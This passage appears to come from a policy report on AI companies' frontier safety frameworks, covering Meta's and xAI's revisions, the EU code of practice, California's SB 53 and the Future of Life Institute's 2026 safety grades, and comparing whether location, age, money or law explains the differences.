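| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | September 2025 | Tighter security and a safety review when a model reaches a critical level of ability |
| Meta | February 2025 | April 2026 | A risk rating before release and a public report on each frontier model |
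| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | June 2026 | A finding that the remaining risk is acceptable before development or release |
| Mistral | None by June 2026 | | |
| Zhipu | None by June 2026 | | |

Zhipu came closer in November 2026, when it and Concordia AI published their framework for open-weight models, 21 months after the deadline. Mistral's leaders doubt that AI could escape human control, so its failure to publish a framework is easier to explain than its decision to sign at Seoul. Mistral gave up nothing by making the promise, and staying off a list that included Google and OpenAI might have looked bad.

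Among the other signatories, those from the same country often behaved differently. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed twelve published frameworks before Anthropic's 2026 revision, including those of ten of the 16 original signatories. In South Korea, Naver had published a framework but Samsung had not, and in the United Arab Emirates, G42 had published one but the Technology Innovation Institute had not. Amazon and Microsoft were on the list, but two other American signatories, IBM and Inflection AI, were not. Some of the signatories without frameworks may have stopped trying to build frontier models.

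### Meta changes its mind about loss of control

Meta, based in Menlo Park, south of San Francisco, was for years the best-known Californian sceptic of existential risk. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, dismissed that risk. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in 2024 that he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having the strongest AI, and described deception by AI systems as a longer-term, theoretical risk.

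The company's first framework reflected those priorities by covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which all involve a human attacker. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a much stricter version on 8 April, which added loss of control. Meta also changed its 2025 threshold, which was whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, to whether the model would contribute substantially to one.

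Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes how the company decides whether to release a model. Staff and outside experts work out how a catastrophe could happen and which abilities a model would need to help cause it. They usually test the model before adding safeguards, and two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, then rate the danger. After engineers add safeguards, the company assesses the remaining risk, and either executive can approve the release, ask for more tests or demand more safeguards. Meta promises a public report on every frontier release, including open-weight ones.

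This is more detailed than anything Mistral or DeepSeek has published, but it leaves the decision with managers who also want the model to succeed. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute objected that the board has no power over releases and that some thresholds remain secret.

Meta's headquarters did not move between the two versions, but its AI leadership and California law both changed. Alexandr Wang, who had co-written a paper that called superintelligence a matter of national security, took charge of Meta's new superintelligence lab in 2025. LeCun left that November. In January 2026, a California law took effect that requires frontier AI companies to report certain incidents, including loss of control. Either the new leaders or the law could explain the revision, and the timing does not show which.

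### xAI and the limits of a founder's fear

xAI's safety commitments were weaker than Elon Musk's warnings about AI would suggest. Musk had warned about AI since 2014, and he told the jury in his 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI that AI could kill everyone. xAI, which he started in the Bay Area in 2023, published only a draft framework in February 2025. The draft applied to future models, and xAI missed its own three-month deadline for a revised version.

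xAI (2025) released the revision that August. Unusually, it included numbers that decided whether a model could go on sale:

- The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry.
- It had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions.

Outsiders can check numerical limits more easily than words like "high" or "critical". The first limit was fairly strict, but the second was so lenient that a model could lie in 49% of the test cases and still pass. xAI called loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", which sounds closer to LeCun's views than to Musk's.

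Later versions tracked legal deadlines. On 31 December 2025, one day before California's law took effect, xAI (2025) issued a version that declared its compliance with that law. xAI (2026) rewrote the framework again on 30 June, using the vocabulary of the European Union's code of practice. xAI added harmful manipulation to its list of main risks and said it would go ahead with a model only if the model's risks were acceptable. This revision brought xAI closer to European rules, but it also removed the limits that outsiders could have checked, because the section on judging acceptable risk gives no figures.

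### How promises became duties

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, until formal European standards replace the code in 2027 or later. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have taken no public position.

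Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act, which covers any company that offers a model in Europe, and has to prove its compliance in some other way. Companies that signed must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and describe how they intend a model to behave. Under the Act as adopted, the European Commission could start fining model makers in August 2026.

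California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made the central promise of Seoul compulsory for large developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises its main duties. A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework and normally report to the state's emergency office every three months on the risks of using its own models. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury.

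*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may be wrong by the time they take effect, but waiting could leave people unprotected. California's law therefore lets companies design their own precautions and requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. The law also does not specify when a company must stop.

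That last omission matters because companies were weakening their promises to stop. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all loosened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Some now consider whether competitors have similar safeguards, although the Seoul text contains no exception for competition. Californian law thus protected the promise to publish but not the more important promise to hold back a dangerous model.

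The companies were divided over SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it, a trade group that represents Google opposed it, and OpenAI and Meta took no public position. In 2024, Musk had supported SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Newsom vetoed, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. By August 2026, OpenAI wanted California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). These companies lobbied the same government from offices less than an hour apart, so Bay Area culture cannot explain their disagreement.

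New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California may go further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November for state safety standards, compulsory independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit AI systems that design their own successors. The recommendations are not yet law, but if legislators agree, a government could for the first time enforce something like the fourth step of the Seoul commitments on Californian labs.

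### How the companies scored

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index is the broadest comparison of what the companies have done. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a survey. Seven experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

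| Company | Founded | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2015 | C (2.28) | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | C (2.01) | C | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 2004 | D+ (1.32) | C- | D- | D+ | Yes |
| Zhipu | 2019 | D- (0.88) | D- | C- | D | Yes |
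| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | D- (0.87) | D- | C- | D | No |
| xAI | 2023 | F (0.65) | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | F (0.47) | F | D- | D- | No |
| Mistral | 2023 | F (0.33) | F | F | D- | No |

This method favours companies that publish a lot in the style of American and British labs. It rewards public whistleblowing policies, published instructions to models and reports to a G7 scheme that the index treats as unavailable to the Chinese companies. Outsiders may never see a safety assessment that a Chinese lab does for its regulator. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often cannot distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. It gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation to reduce the problem, and Zeng Yi, who led much of the work on the Beijing AI Principles, was on the panel.

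The institute also grades companies on whether they answered its survey and whether they endorsed its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Zhipu's Zhang Peng was the only chief executive among the nine companies to sign the call.

The grades for current harms are a rough check on the bias because they depend more on model tests and known incidents. Zhipu and Alibaba did better than Meta on this measure but worse on information sharing, so an index that relied less on disclosure would probably have narrowed their gap with Meta. It would not have helped Mistral or xAI, which both work under Western law and publish in English but failed on current harms too. For xAI, reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of children.

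### Place, age, money or law

Location predicts these results poorly, because the four Bay Area companies range from first to seventh and the three companies that failed come from three continents.

The three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were all founded in 2023, and none of the other six was. If three failing grades had fallen at random among the nine companies, the chance of their landing on exactly these three would have been 1 in 84. A pattern noticed afterwards deserves less weight than one predicted in advance, but this one fits the idea of organisational imprinting, since all three companies joined a race that was already under way. Youth alone is a weaker explanation, because Anthropic published its framework when it was less than three years old, and Mistral is now older than that.

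Musk's two AI labs suggest that when a lab was founded affected its safety commitments. In 2015 he helped start OpenAI in the Bay Area, and its founders promised to put safety first. In 2023 he started xAI in the same region with much weaker commitments, though he was still warning about extinction. However, his co-founders may have been responsible for much of OpenAI's early caution, so the difference can't be attributed to the date alone.

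Money explains little about which labs published safety policies. Cohere and Magic, both far smaller than Meta, appear on METR's list, while xAI could afford some of the world's largest data centres and still missed its own deadline. Thorough testing costs more than publishing a policy, and a shortage of staff or computing power may have limited it at Mistral and the Chinese labs.

Law is the best explanation for the recent revisions. xAI's changes came almost exactly on the legal deadlines, and OpenAI published a framework in May 2026 that covered both the Californian law and the European code, according to Aesop Academy (2026). But no law required the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in 2023 and 2024. Law also had less effect on Mistral, the company closest to the European regulators. It signed the EU's code but had published no framework by June 2026, although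 it may have shown one to officials in private.
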